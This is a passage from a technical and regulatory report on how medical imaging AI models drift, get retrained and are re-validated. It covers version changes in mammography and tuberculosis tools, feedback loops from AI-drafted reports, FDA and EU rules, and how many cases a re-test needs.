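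Only the heart images, from MIMIC-CXR, were split by date, so the agents fine-tuned six of the 14 classifiers whose monitoring data had not drifted. They fine-tuned the EfficientNet brain tumour model because its precision for one tumour type fell from 0.995 to 0.941, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. With so many measures for each model, at least one will often cross a fixed 5% limit by chance.

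InceptionV3's drop to 60% accuracy on COVID-19 scans is too large for chance and cannot be drift, because three other networks classified the same scans with accuracy within two percentage points of their original results. The fault probably lay in the InceptionV3 model or in how the software ran it. Fine-tuning hid the problem without identifying its cause. When a model suddenly fails in a hospital, staff should look for a software error before they retrain it.

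The heart results are better evidence of ageing, because all four networks did worse on the monitoring data, by 1.2 to 9.1 points. InceptionV3's accuracy fell from 87% to 52% on one class but rose from 79% to 96% on the other. This looks like the shifts in mammography scores, where a new threshold recovered much of the lost performance. The main results do not include AUROC, which would have shown whether fine-tuning was necessary.

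To limit forgetting, ReclAIm adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values:

total loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ‖

Here θᵢ are the current weights, θ₀,ᵢ the original ones and λ the strength of the penalty. The method needs none of the original training data, which suits a hospital that bought its model. But it restrains every weight equally, whether or not the weight mattered to the original model. In the example with two scanners, it would hold back both weights and leave some error on each scanner. Tzanis and Klontzas did not test how much of their original performance the fine-tuned models had lost.

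Fine-tuning took little computing time, about five minutes per model on average. The system mainly requires correct labels for recent images, which Tzanis and Klontzas suggest extracting automatically from radiologists' reports. They also recommend that a person approve each update.

### A new version can shift the scores

An update can change a model's outputs even if the images stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography tool, on the same 117,709 screening examinations from Norway, all from one model of Siemens machine. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk.

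| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for cancers found at screening | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| Cancers found at screening that scored 10 (of 737) | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers that scored 10 (of 200) | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| All examinations that scored 10 | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |
| Radiologists' false alarms that scored 10 (of 3,071) | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |

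Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The newer version was clearly better at recognising the cancers that radiologists had found, but a service that sends every score of 10 for extra reading would have about 5% more of that reading to do. The newer version would also agree with more of the radiologists' false alarms, which could make unnecessary recalls harder to avoid.

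Some individual results also got worse. The scores of eleven cancers found at screening dropped below 10, including three that both radiologists had rated as intermediate or high suspicion. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell below it, so almost a quarter of these women moved into or out of the group scoring 10, even though its total size was nearly unchanged.

A new version can also make an old threshold unsuitable. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (2025), Codlin, Vo and colleagues tested two versions of a tuberculosis tool on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61.

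| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

If the screening programme had kept its threshold with the new version of the tool, it would have run 570 more tests to find 17 more people with tuberculosis. Changing the threshold removed most of the extra testing, but also the gain in sensitivity. At the operating point programmes use, the new version was no better than the old one. Most people in the sample had X-rays that a radiologist had already judged suspicious, so the numbers would differ in ordinary screening.

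To set a local threshold, a programme may first have to screen people without the software to collect enough results, and Codlin and colleagues warn that each new version may require repeating this work. *Beyond overall accuracy* recommends locking the version in use, running the new one silently beside it, recalibrating, and keeping a plan for returning to the previous version.

Not every update needs a full test. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, the developer's changes to the model's architecture led to complete calibration testing, but corrections to the code did not. Before skipping the full test for a code correction, a hospital could run the old and new versions on a fixed set of scans. If every score matches, the correction probably hasn't changed the model's behaviour. This check is harder with general-purpose models because their suppliers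 control the updates. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later.

### A new encoder breaks the old classifiers

Replacing a foundation model's encoder has wider effects because a hospital may have built many classifiers on its embeddings. Training determines what the numbers in an embedding mean, so the new encoder might store in its fifth number what the old one stored in its ninetieth. A classifier that uses the fifth number would then get the wrong information.

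Changing the version of a model can break a classifier trained on its output, as a test with satellite images shows. Yang and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation*, used a model that summarises a year of satellite data for each patch of land as an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. A classifier that recognised four types of land cover had an accuracy of 0.937 on embeddings from the version it was trained on and 0.061 on those from another version, far worse than guessing. The software gave no error message because both versions produce embeddings of the same length.

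Yang and Feng then trained a small network to convert one version's embeddings into the other's, using several thousand locations that both versions had processed. Accuracy recovered to 0.917 without any change to the classifier. A hospital could create similar pairs of embeddings by running its stored scans through both encoders, without needing diagnoses or volunteers.

The converter was less reliable at a new group of sites, where it scored 0.597, compared with 0.784 for a converter trained on data from those sites. Yet the first converter's embeddings were closer to the real ones on average. A close match between embeddings does not guarantee correct answers, so a hospital would have to check the classifier's diagnoses.

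Yang and Feng converted older embeddings for a classifier trained on newer ones. A hospital that upgrades its encoder but keeps its classifiers needs to convert new embeddings for classifiers trained on old ones. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) warns that forcing new embeddings to match weaker old ones can lose the new model's improvements. Conversion could keep the classifiers running while the hospital collects the labels to retrain them, but it may not bring the benefits of the upgrade.

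### Retraining on reports that AI helped to write

Many of the labels for retraining come from radiologists' reports, and AI is beginning to influence those reports. Suppose 100 patients have fluid around a lung. The AI finds it in 80 and drafts a normal report for the other 20. Radiologists correct 14 of those drafts and overlook the error in six. The hospital's records then list 94 patients with fluid, so the AI appears to have found 85% of cases (80 of 94) when it really found 80%. Retraining the AI on these records would teach it that six of the cases it missed are normal.

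He, Xiang and colleagues tested an extreme version of this feedback in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026). They trained a vision-language model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained a new copy on the first model's reports, and continued for four generations. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same real X-rays, so any decline had to come from the reports.

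The reports became almost identical. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%, and the vocabulary shrank from 8,186 words to 94. False reassurance, meaning a report of no acute findings when the X-ray showed a serious finding, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Real images did not prevent the decline because training rewarded the model for reproducing the reports, whatever the images showed.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax falls from 82% to 30%, but in another, the final model reports it in 95% of images. The paper also gives the initial share of normal reports as both 40% and 60%. The loss of variety is clear, but the exact rates of missed disease are less certain.

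No hospital would deliberately train only on unedited AI reports, and radiologists' corrections should slow the process. But checking takes effort. When two doctors edited AI-written hospital discharge summaries in the same study, they had to rewrite 57% of the content from the model trained on human summaries and about 88% of the content from the last two generations.

Mixing in real data helped, but small amounts were not enough. In a separate test with a text-only model, the vocabulary of generated reports fell from 3,611 words to 62 without real data. When a quarter of the training reports were real and the researchers filtered the rest for quality, the vocabulary still fell to 93 words. Larger shares of real reports worked better, but adding more AI-written ones did not solve the problem.

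He and colleagues recommend tracking where data come from and keeping authentic records for retraining. A hospital would need to record which reports began as AI drafts, because nobody can reliably tell years later. It could also ask radiologists to read a small sample of scans without seeing the AI's results, then use their labels to retrain the model and to measure how far ordinary reports have moved towards the AI's results.

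### When to retrain, and on how much data

Ong and colleagues argue that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining, although banks and retailers routinely update their models and track the versions. They think researchers may avoid the subject because grants and prestigious journals seem to favour building new models over maintaining old ones. Companies do retrain medical AI, but usually keep what they learn private.

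One team applied a model that outlines the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina, to scans of people with macular degeneration. The model had been trained only on healthy eyes, and in one patient it labelled a large detachment beneath the retina as choroid. After the team fine-tuned it on newly labelled scans of diseased eyes, it outlined the choroid in that scan almost perfectly. But the team had no established way to determine how many labelled scans it needed for each stage of the disease, or how to keep the model accurate on healthy eyes.

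They cite one study in which continual learning generalised better than occasional fine-tuning, and both did better than the original model. There is less evidence for foundation models. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, reports that most tests of continual adaptation give a model a series of benchmark tasks, as Alcmaeon's tests did, instead of following real changes at a hospital. It finds no basis yet for preferring any particular update trigger, retraining schedule or way of preserving old abilities.

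## Re-validating imaging AI after it is in use

Re-validation means testing a model again on current local data after the model or its inputs have changed. As of December 2026, US and EU rules make manufacturers responsible for most of this testing and tie it mainly to product changes. A hospital's new scanner changes the model's inputs but not the product, so re-validation then depends largely on voluntary standards and the hospital's own staff.

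### Planned changes under US rules

A company generally needs marketing authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a diagnostic AI tool in the United States. If it later changes the tool in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. Retraining a model every year could therefore mean applying every year, which gives companies a reason not to update an ageing model.

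A predetermined change control plan removes much of this burden. The company submits the plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises it, the company can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The current advice is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance issued in August 2025. The edition it replaced, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), names the three parts of a plan:

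1. The description of modifications is a list of the specific changes the company intends to make.
2. The modification protocol covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will limit the risks.

Suppose a company sells a mammography tool and expects X-ray machine makers to keep updating their software. Its planned modification could be a new decision threshold for each software version. The protocol might require scores from several thousand women examined on the updated machines, separate cases for testing the new threshold, a minimum sensitivity of 88%, and a return to the old threshold if the new one fails. The impact assessment would compare the cancers missed if the threshold is too high with the healthy women recalled if it is too low. In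 the 2023 Grampian study, the team kept its old thresholds partly because approvals for recalibration were hard to get. A plan like this should prevent such delays.

The guidance is not binding, and a company can choose another approach that satisfies the law. A plan covers only the changes that the company foresaw, so a company that decided to replace the encoder or add a new diagnosis would probably have to apply again. The company's plan does not commit its customers to anything. If a hospital doesn't mention that its machines have new software, the company may not know that a threshold needs to be reset.

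### The FDA and drift after release

The FDA has not yet settled how companies should detect drift once a product is in hospitals. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. According to MedTech Dive, the draft covers monitoring after release, partly because models can become less accurate over time.

The January 2025 draft is still the latest version because the FDA has not finished the final one. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the agency's device centre put the final guidance on its B-list, for documents it will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now one of the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

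In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), the FDA also asked companies, hospitals and others which performance measures they use, what prompts them to look more closely at a tool, and what they do when its performance declines. Such basic questions suggest that the agency had not settled on a method of its own. It observed that companies mostly evaluate devices on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency stressed that the request, which closed for comments on 1 December 2025, was neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy.

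US manufacturers already have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries. These rules work better for a broken infusion pump than for a model that slowly loses accuracy. If a tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, no single missed tumour is clearly due to the fall, because the tool always missed some. If a radiologist notices a wrong result and disregards the result, the patient isn't harmed and the hospital doesn't have to report it.

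### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires a manufacturer to keep collecting data on each device's performance for as long as it is in use. Most diagnostic software falls into class IIa or higher. The manufacturer has to update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa and at least every year for the higher classes. It also has to tell its notified body, the private organisation that certifies the device, about substantial changes it plans to make.

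Manufacturers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. The second duty suits drift better than the American rules do because it concerns rates. A jump in false alarms after a mammography upgrade might qualify, but the manufacturer would first have to learn about it.

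The AI Act adds a second set of rules. Rotalinti and colleagues expect it to treat AI medical devices as high-risk systems, with duties for both the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its original timetable set August 2027 for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. Neither date has arrived, so in practice the device regulation still governs these products.

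Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a provider will need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned the change in the original assessment. This exception is similar to the American change control plan. The Act also requires hospitals to monitor a system according to its instructions and to tell the provider if they notice a risk. Hospitals must also make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

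### When only the scanner changes

A new scanner, a new reconstruction setting or an upgrade to an X-ray machine's software does not change the AI tool's code or weights. Neither jurisdiction treats any of these as a modification of the tool, so the change control rules do not apply.

| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The company makes a change it had planned | It follows the authorised plan and does not apply again | No new conformity assessment once the AI Act's duties apply |
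| The company makes a major change it had not planned | It normally applies to the FDA again | It informs the notified body, and will need a new conformity assessment under the AI Act |
| The hospital installs a scanner that the tool's instructions cover | No required re-test of the tool | No specific re-test, but the AI Act will make the hospital responsible for suitable input data |
| The hospital installs a scanner outside the instructions | Off-label use, at the hospital's risk | Use outside the intended purpose, at the hospital's risk |

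In the United States, the closest thing to a trigger for re-validation is the tool's instructions. They list which images the tool accepts, so a hospital that buys an unlisted scanner has a clear reason to stop and re-test it. But instructions that name a machine only by its model would still cover that model after a software upgrade. In Grampian, the recall rate jumped after such an upgrade even though the machines stayed the same.

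The law can require a test after equipment changes, as US rules do for mammography. A medical physicist must evaluate a mammography machine after a clinic installs it or replaces a major component. The physicist checks the radiation dose and image quality, but not the AI tool that reads the images. An upgraded machine could easily pass even if the upgrade makes the AI tool less reliable, since human readers in Grampian coped with the new software while the tool did not.

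The AI Act's duty on input data comes closer to what a hospital needs, since the hospital controls which scanner it uses. But the Act sets no test for whether data are representative enough. A hospital can't judge this unless the company discloses which scanners supplied the training images, and even a list of scanner models might not include their software versions.

For now, a hospital's best protection is a rule that nobody changes a scanner, protocol or reconstruction setting without telling whoever looks after the AI tools. Monitoring image headers is less reliable, because in one CT test the kernel field stayed the same when the amount of iterative processing changed.

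### The ACR-SIIM practice parameter

The most detailed instructions for hospitals come from a professional society, the American College of Radiology (ACR). At the ACR's 2026 annual meeting, its council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) (American College of Radiology, 2026). ACR parameters take effect on 1 October of the year they pass.

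The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that a practice set up a governance group that includes at least one imaging physician and excludes the vendors of the tools under discussion. The group should keep an inventory of every tool, with its version, intended use, test results and any change control plan the FDA has authorised. It should also decide in advance when to go back to an earlier version or retire a tool.

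Acceptance testing happens before full use, either in a system separate from patient care or with a few users. The practice agrees what performance is acceptable and then tests the tool on the practice's own images. These should come from a variety of manufacturers, machine models and protocols, and include both good and poor images, as well as low-dose or AI-processed ones where relevant. A practice following this advice would have tested a mammography tool on images from each of its machines, and in Grampian this would have shown the 47.7% recall rate before any woman received a letter.

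Monitoring should be continuous, with regular reports on accuracy, calibration, drift and results in patient subgroups. Staff should also check that the right scans reach the right tool, and record whether doctors accept or reject its results. The practice decides who can take a tool offline.

The parameter gives specific rules for suspending a tool only in relation to children, and leaves other rules to the practice. It says the practice should consider suspending a tool if its performance in children drops significantly, if children's scans repeatedly go to the wrong tool, or if doctors keep overriding its results in children. A screening service like Grampian's could have decided to stop using its tool if it flagged more than 18% of women in a month. That rule would have worked, because the monthly rates on all four upgraded machines rose from below that limit to above it. The service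 would also need a lower limit, because a sudden fall in recalls can mean missed cancers.

The parameter goes further than the law does on scanner changes, because it makes medical physicists responsible for assessing how changes in hardware and protocols affect AI tools. But it does not require a practice to repeat acceptance testing after each change or specify sample sizes or minimum accuracy. It also excludes AI used for image reconstruction, although it warns that such software can affect tools that later read the images. A hospital that adopts deep-learning reconstruction for CT therefore gets advice about the nodule detector but not about the reconstruction network.

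The College describes its parameters as educational, not as a legal standard of care. It cites a 2013 case in which the Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat one of the College's standards as setting national rules. It also cites a 2003 Arizona appeal in which a concurring opinion found such published standards useful for deciding what care a doctor owed. A hospital that ignored the AI parameter would break no rule, but it might have to explain its decision in court.

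### Comparing AI results with reports

Few hospitals have the staff to label scans specially for monitoring. The College's Assess-AI registry uses something they already have, the radiologist's report. According to the American College of Radiology, the process has four steps:

1. The hospital's software sends the registry the AI results, the reports without patients' identities, and details such as the type of scanner.
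2. A large language model reads each report and extracts a label, for example whether the radiologist saw bleeding in the brain.
3. The registry calculates how often the AI result and the label agree, over time and in comparison with other hospitals using AI for the same purpose.
4. Staff at the hospital look up the scans on which they disagree.

Suppose a tool for detecting bleeding reads 1,000 head scans a month, of which 100 show a bleed. It finds 90 of the bleeds and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 scans, so it agrees with the radiologists on 945 scans, or 94.5%. If its sensitivity then falls from 90% to 80%, agreement falls only to 93.5%, but the number of bleeds it misses doubles from 10 to 20, which is much easier to notice. A hospital should therefore track missed bleeds and false flags separately.

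Labelling errors can distort the tool's measured sensitivity. If the language model mislabels 2% of reports at random, it will record bleeds in about 18 patients who had none, and the tool will seem to have missed about 17 of them. Its measured sensitivity would be about 77% when the true figure is 90%, and about 68% after the true figure falls to 80%. The measured drop of about 9 points is close to the true drop of 10, although both measured levels are too low. The drops are comparable only while the labelling errors stay constant, so a new version of the language model or a new report template could look like drift in the AI tool.

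Radiologists who see the AI result before they write can also repeat its mistakes in their reports, as in the earlier retraining example. Those shared mistakes would count as successes in the registry.

The registry covers 12 uses, including bleeding in the brain, collapsed lung, spinal fractures and breast density. It does not yet cover detection of breast cancer or lung nodules, so it would not have helped with the mammography recalls or the CT nodules described earlier. Cancer would be harder to include because a report of a suspicious mass is not a diagnosis.

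### Accreditation from 2027

On 1 December 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) announced an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind, with ten pilot sites starting in early 2027. Assessors will look at governance, security and privacy, technical integration, acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. The programme will cover FDA-regulated tools and some that the FDA does not regulate as medical devices.

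Accreditation of this kind examines whether a facility has a process and follows it. A facility could pass with a careful monitoring plan even if one of its tools was getting worse too slowly for the plan to detect. US law also doesn't require this accreditation, though it requires every mammography facility to be accredited for its X-ray work.

### How many cancers a re-test needs

The rules and standards generally leave open how many scans a re-test should include. For rare diseases, this may be the hardest part. Let p₀ be the sensitivity a hospital expects and p₁ the lower value it wants to detect. The number of confirmed positive cases it needs is:

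n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

The two z values depend on how much error the hospital accepts. They are 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm (a one-sided test) and 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the calculation is (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357)² ÷ 0.05², which gives 253 after rounding up.

Each of those 253 patients has to have the disease. If screening finds 8 cancers per 1,000 women, the service needs about 31,600 examinations.

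| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed positives | Examinations at 8 cancers per 1,000 | Examinations if 1 patient in 10 is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 8,625 | 690 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 31,625 | 2,530 |
| 90% to 88% | 1,471 | 183,875 | 14,710 |

The five Grampian machines together examined about 1,550 women a month, so the service would need 20 months to detect a fall to 85%. Detecting the same fall on a single machine would take eight and a half years. Even with 253 cancers, the service would miss such a fall one time in five.

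A screening service will detect a rise in false alarms long before a rise in missed cancers, because almost everyone it screens is healthy. By the same formula, detecting a fall in specificity from 95% to 93% requires results from 822 healthy women, or about two weeks of screening in Grampian.

The figure of 253 is also optimistic because it assumes that the original 90% is exactly known and that the hospital tests only once. If the hospital has to estimate the original figure from its own earlier cases, it needs about 540 cancers from before the change and another 540 from after it. A hospital that repeats a 5% test every month, each time on new cases, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it needs a stricter limit or a method designed for repeated checks, such as CUSUM.

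The third problem is that missed cancers are discovered late. The 8 in 1,000 are cancers that screening found. A woman whose cancer both the readers and the AI missed counts as healthy until she develops symptoms or attends her next screening. Sensitivity calculated from screening results alone is therefore too high. In the Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions, the older version gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, but to 78% once the analysis included cancers diagnosed between rounds.

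A hospital can shorten the wait in some situations. If the company changes the model, the hospital can compare the old and new versions on images from a few hundred past cancer cases the same day. If the hospital changes the scanner, its stored images come from the old machine and can't be used to check how the model performs on the new one. The quick test is therefore available for model changes, which regulators already control, but not for scanner changes, which they mostly leave to hospitals. CT is a partial exception, because a hospital can reconstruct recent raw data with both the old and new settings.

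Services can also pool their results. Twenty services of Grampian's size, using the same tool and the same type of machine, would together record 253 cancers in a month. But pooling can hide a local failure. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 60% at one of the twenty, the pooled figure would fall only to 88.5%, and detecting that drop would take more than 1,471 cancers. Pooling works best when services group their results by machine and software version, since machines with the same software are likely to drift together.

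### What counts as a significant change

Statistical tests can detect changes that don't matter to patients and miss dangerous ones that are rare. Rotalinti and colleagues therefore propose judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. They suggest that manufacturers set two limits in advance, a lower one that triggers a warning and a higher one that requires action. An unexpected improvement in performance also deserves investigation, because it shows that something about the data has changed.

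There is no universal measure of how much drift affects a model. Possible measures include the fall in AUROC, the increase in calibration error, and the number of patients whose care would change. The choice of measure can determine whether the drift is considered important. In Soliman's study, for example, changing the CT reconstruction kernel changed the follow-up category of some nodules without significantly changing the detector's confidence.

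The right response to drift also depends on what the tool is used for. In screening, false positives mainly create extra work, so a service might tolerate more of them. In diagnosis or emergency triage, even a small rise in missed cases can endanger patients. If such a tool drifts suddenly and by a large amount, Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that manufacturers and hospitals might suspend it, investigate urgently or notify the authorities. A small, gradual drift in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and recalibration at the next routine update.

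Drift can have legal as well as clinical consequences. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, treats fairness as a condition for using personal data, and a model that drifts until it disadvantages some patients could breach that condition. A change that is clinically minor overall could therefore still matter legally if it mainly affects one ethnic group.

To find the cause, the group suggests checking first whether performance has deteriorated, then whether the patients or the measurements have changed, and then whether the labels or definitions have. This order makes sense for common findings that can be confirmed quickly. In cancer screening, the first step could take 20 months, while a log of equipment changes takes minutes to read, so a service would do better to start with the second step.

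The framework does not include numerical limits, which would have to depend on the tool, so the manufacturer has to propose them and the regulator has to decide whether they are strict enough. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to prefer wide limits, so it would help if hospitals could see them before buying.

### Who does the work

Rotalinti and colleagues find that emerging rules make manufacturers mainly responsible for monitoring. Regulators generally don't monitor performance continuously themselves, but use audits and reporting requirements to check that manufacturers do. In its practice parameter, the American College of Radiology holds practices and their doctors ultimately responsible for the care they give with AI. Both positions can be true, since the first concerns the product and the second concerns patient care. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools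 in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement from five radiology societies, suggests that if care falls below standard, the developer and the hospital may be liable as well as the doctor.

Testing an imaging model after a scanner change is difficult because it requires knowing both when the hospital upgraded its scanners and which scanners the model was trained on. The hospital rarely has the training information, and the company that developed the model can't see the upgrade.

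Often nobody is responsible for re-validating a model in use. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts, most of them American, including clinicians, computer scientists and specialists in law and policy. Nearly all of them discussed drift and its dangers, but none described a well-resourced, structured programme for dealing with it. Most institutions improvised their checks. One informatics chief recalled that their hospital had monitored nothing five years earlier and had begun with one check a year.

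Several groups seemed unsuited to re-validating imaging AI in use. One machine-learning researcher did not consider it part of the role. IT departments were too busy keeping older systems running. Doctors had neither the time nor the training to spot patterns across hundreds of patients, and one legal expert compared relying on them to sending off a whole football team except the goalkeeper. The software engineers who understood a model often left for better-paid work. One computer scientist described a hospital laboratory system, which did not use AI, that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice. The same could happen with a model's scores.

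Owens and colleagues suspect that some of this ignorance is convenient, because a hospital may avoid liability for harm it never knew about and so has little incentive to look for it. This claim is hard to test with interviews, and the sample was small and drawn from people with academic ties. The study also covered healthcare AI in general and predates the practice parameter. Still, the incentive is real enough that a voluntary standard may attract mostly hospitals that were already careful.

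One participant suggested hospital laboratories as a better model. Under US law, a laboratory must check on its own premises that a test works, even if the FDA has approved it. It must also appoint a director who is responsible for this and submit to inspections. An equivalent rule for imaging AI would require each hospital to name one person who must sign off on every tool after a change of scanner. The practice parameter is a step in this direction because it calls for practices to decide who can switch a tool off, but it leaves enforcement to them.

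### Small hospitals

Re-validation costs more per patient in a small hospital, because a test needs as many cases there as in a large one. A clinic that performs 3,000 screening mammograms a year would find about 24 cancers. It would take more than ten years to collect 253 for a test, longer than it is likely to keep the machine. It would also need much the same governance group, inventory and stop rules as a hospital 20 times its size.

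Brady and colleagues worry that rich hospitals will have better AI tools than poor ones. Monitoring could widen this gap even if both buy the same tool. A legal expert interviewed by Owens and colleagues gave the example of a model that works well at a large academic centre but fails at a community clinic in southern Idaho, where nobody would notice. A small clinic is less able to detect a failure, and it may also have older scanners and different patients, which make failure more likely.

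The practice parameter allows one person to fill several roles and lets practices share staff with a vendor, a larger organisation or a regional group. Sharing results could help even more. If 15 clinics of 3,000 women each used the same tool on the same type of machine, together they would collect 253 cancer cases in about eight and a half months. A registry could organise this, but it would need cancer diagnoses, which small clinics may never receive because they often send patients elsewhere for biopsies.

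Until such arrangements exist, a small clinic can rely on checks that need few cases. It can compare the share of women the tool flags in the weeks after an equipment change with the share before. With 250 women a month, a jump from 5% to 15% would be obvious in the first month, but a loss of sensitivity would not. A clinic that can't tell whether its tool is missing more cancers should at least not let it replace a human reader.

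### One model with many uses

A foundation model needs more tests because each of its uses can fail separately. Prima, the brain MRI model from Michigan, makes 52 diagnoses. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% would take 253 positive cases per diagnosis, or about 13,000 in all. The health system performs roughly 29,400 brain MRIs a year, so a condition found in one scan in 1,000 would supply about 29 cases a year and take almost nine years to test.

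Testing many diagnoses also produces more false alarms. If a hospital tests 52 diagnoses independently, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 93% chance of at least one even when nothing is wrong. It can make each test stricter so that the overall chance falls to 5%, but then it needs about 600 positive cases per diagnosis instead of 253. Testing Siemens, GE and Philips scanners separately would triple the number of tests.

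The labeling work doesn't grow to the same extent, because one radiologist's reading of a scan can supply the answer for all 52 diagnoses, so the hospital can reuse the same set of scans. The shared encoder also makes some checks easier. If a new scanner barely changes the embeddings, most of the classifiers are probably safe, although a small change could still matter to one that depends on a faint signal. The hospital can then use its limited supply of expert labels on the diagnoses where a mistake would do the most harm.

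This approach fails for a model that writes free text, because there is no fixed list of diagnoses to test. The model might report a finding that nobody thought to check, or leave out one that it reported a month earlier. According to the College's practice parameter, foundation models that produce such general interpretations were not on sale for patient care in the United States when it was written, and practices that use AI built on them face drift, unpredictable behaviour and unclear liability.

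In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The law firm Katten notes that the paper is not guidance and covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. The agency received more than 500 comments, which gave sharply differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A hospital that uses such a model has to draw up its own list of findings to test, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the hospital changes a scanner.
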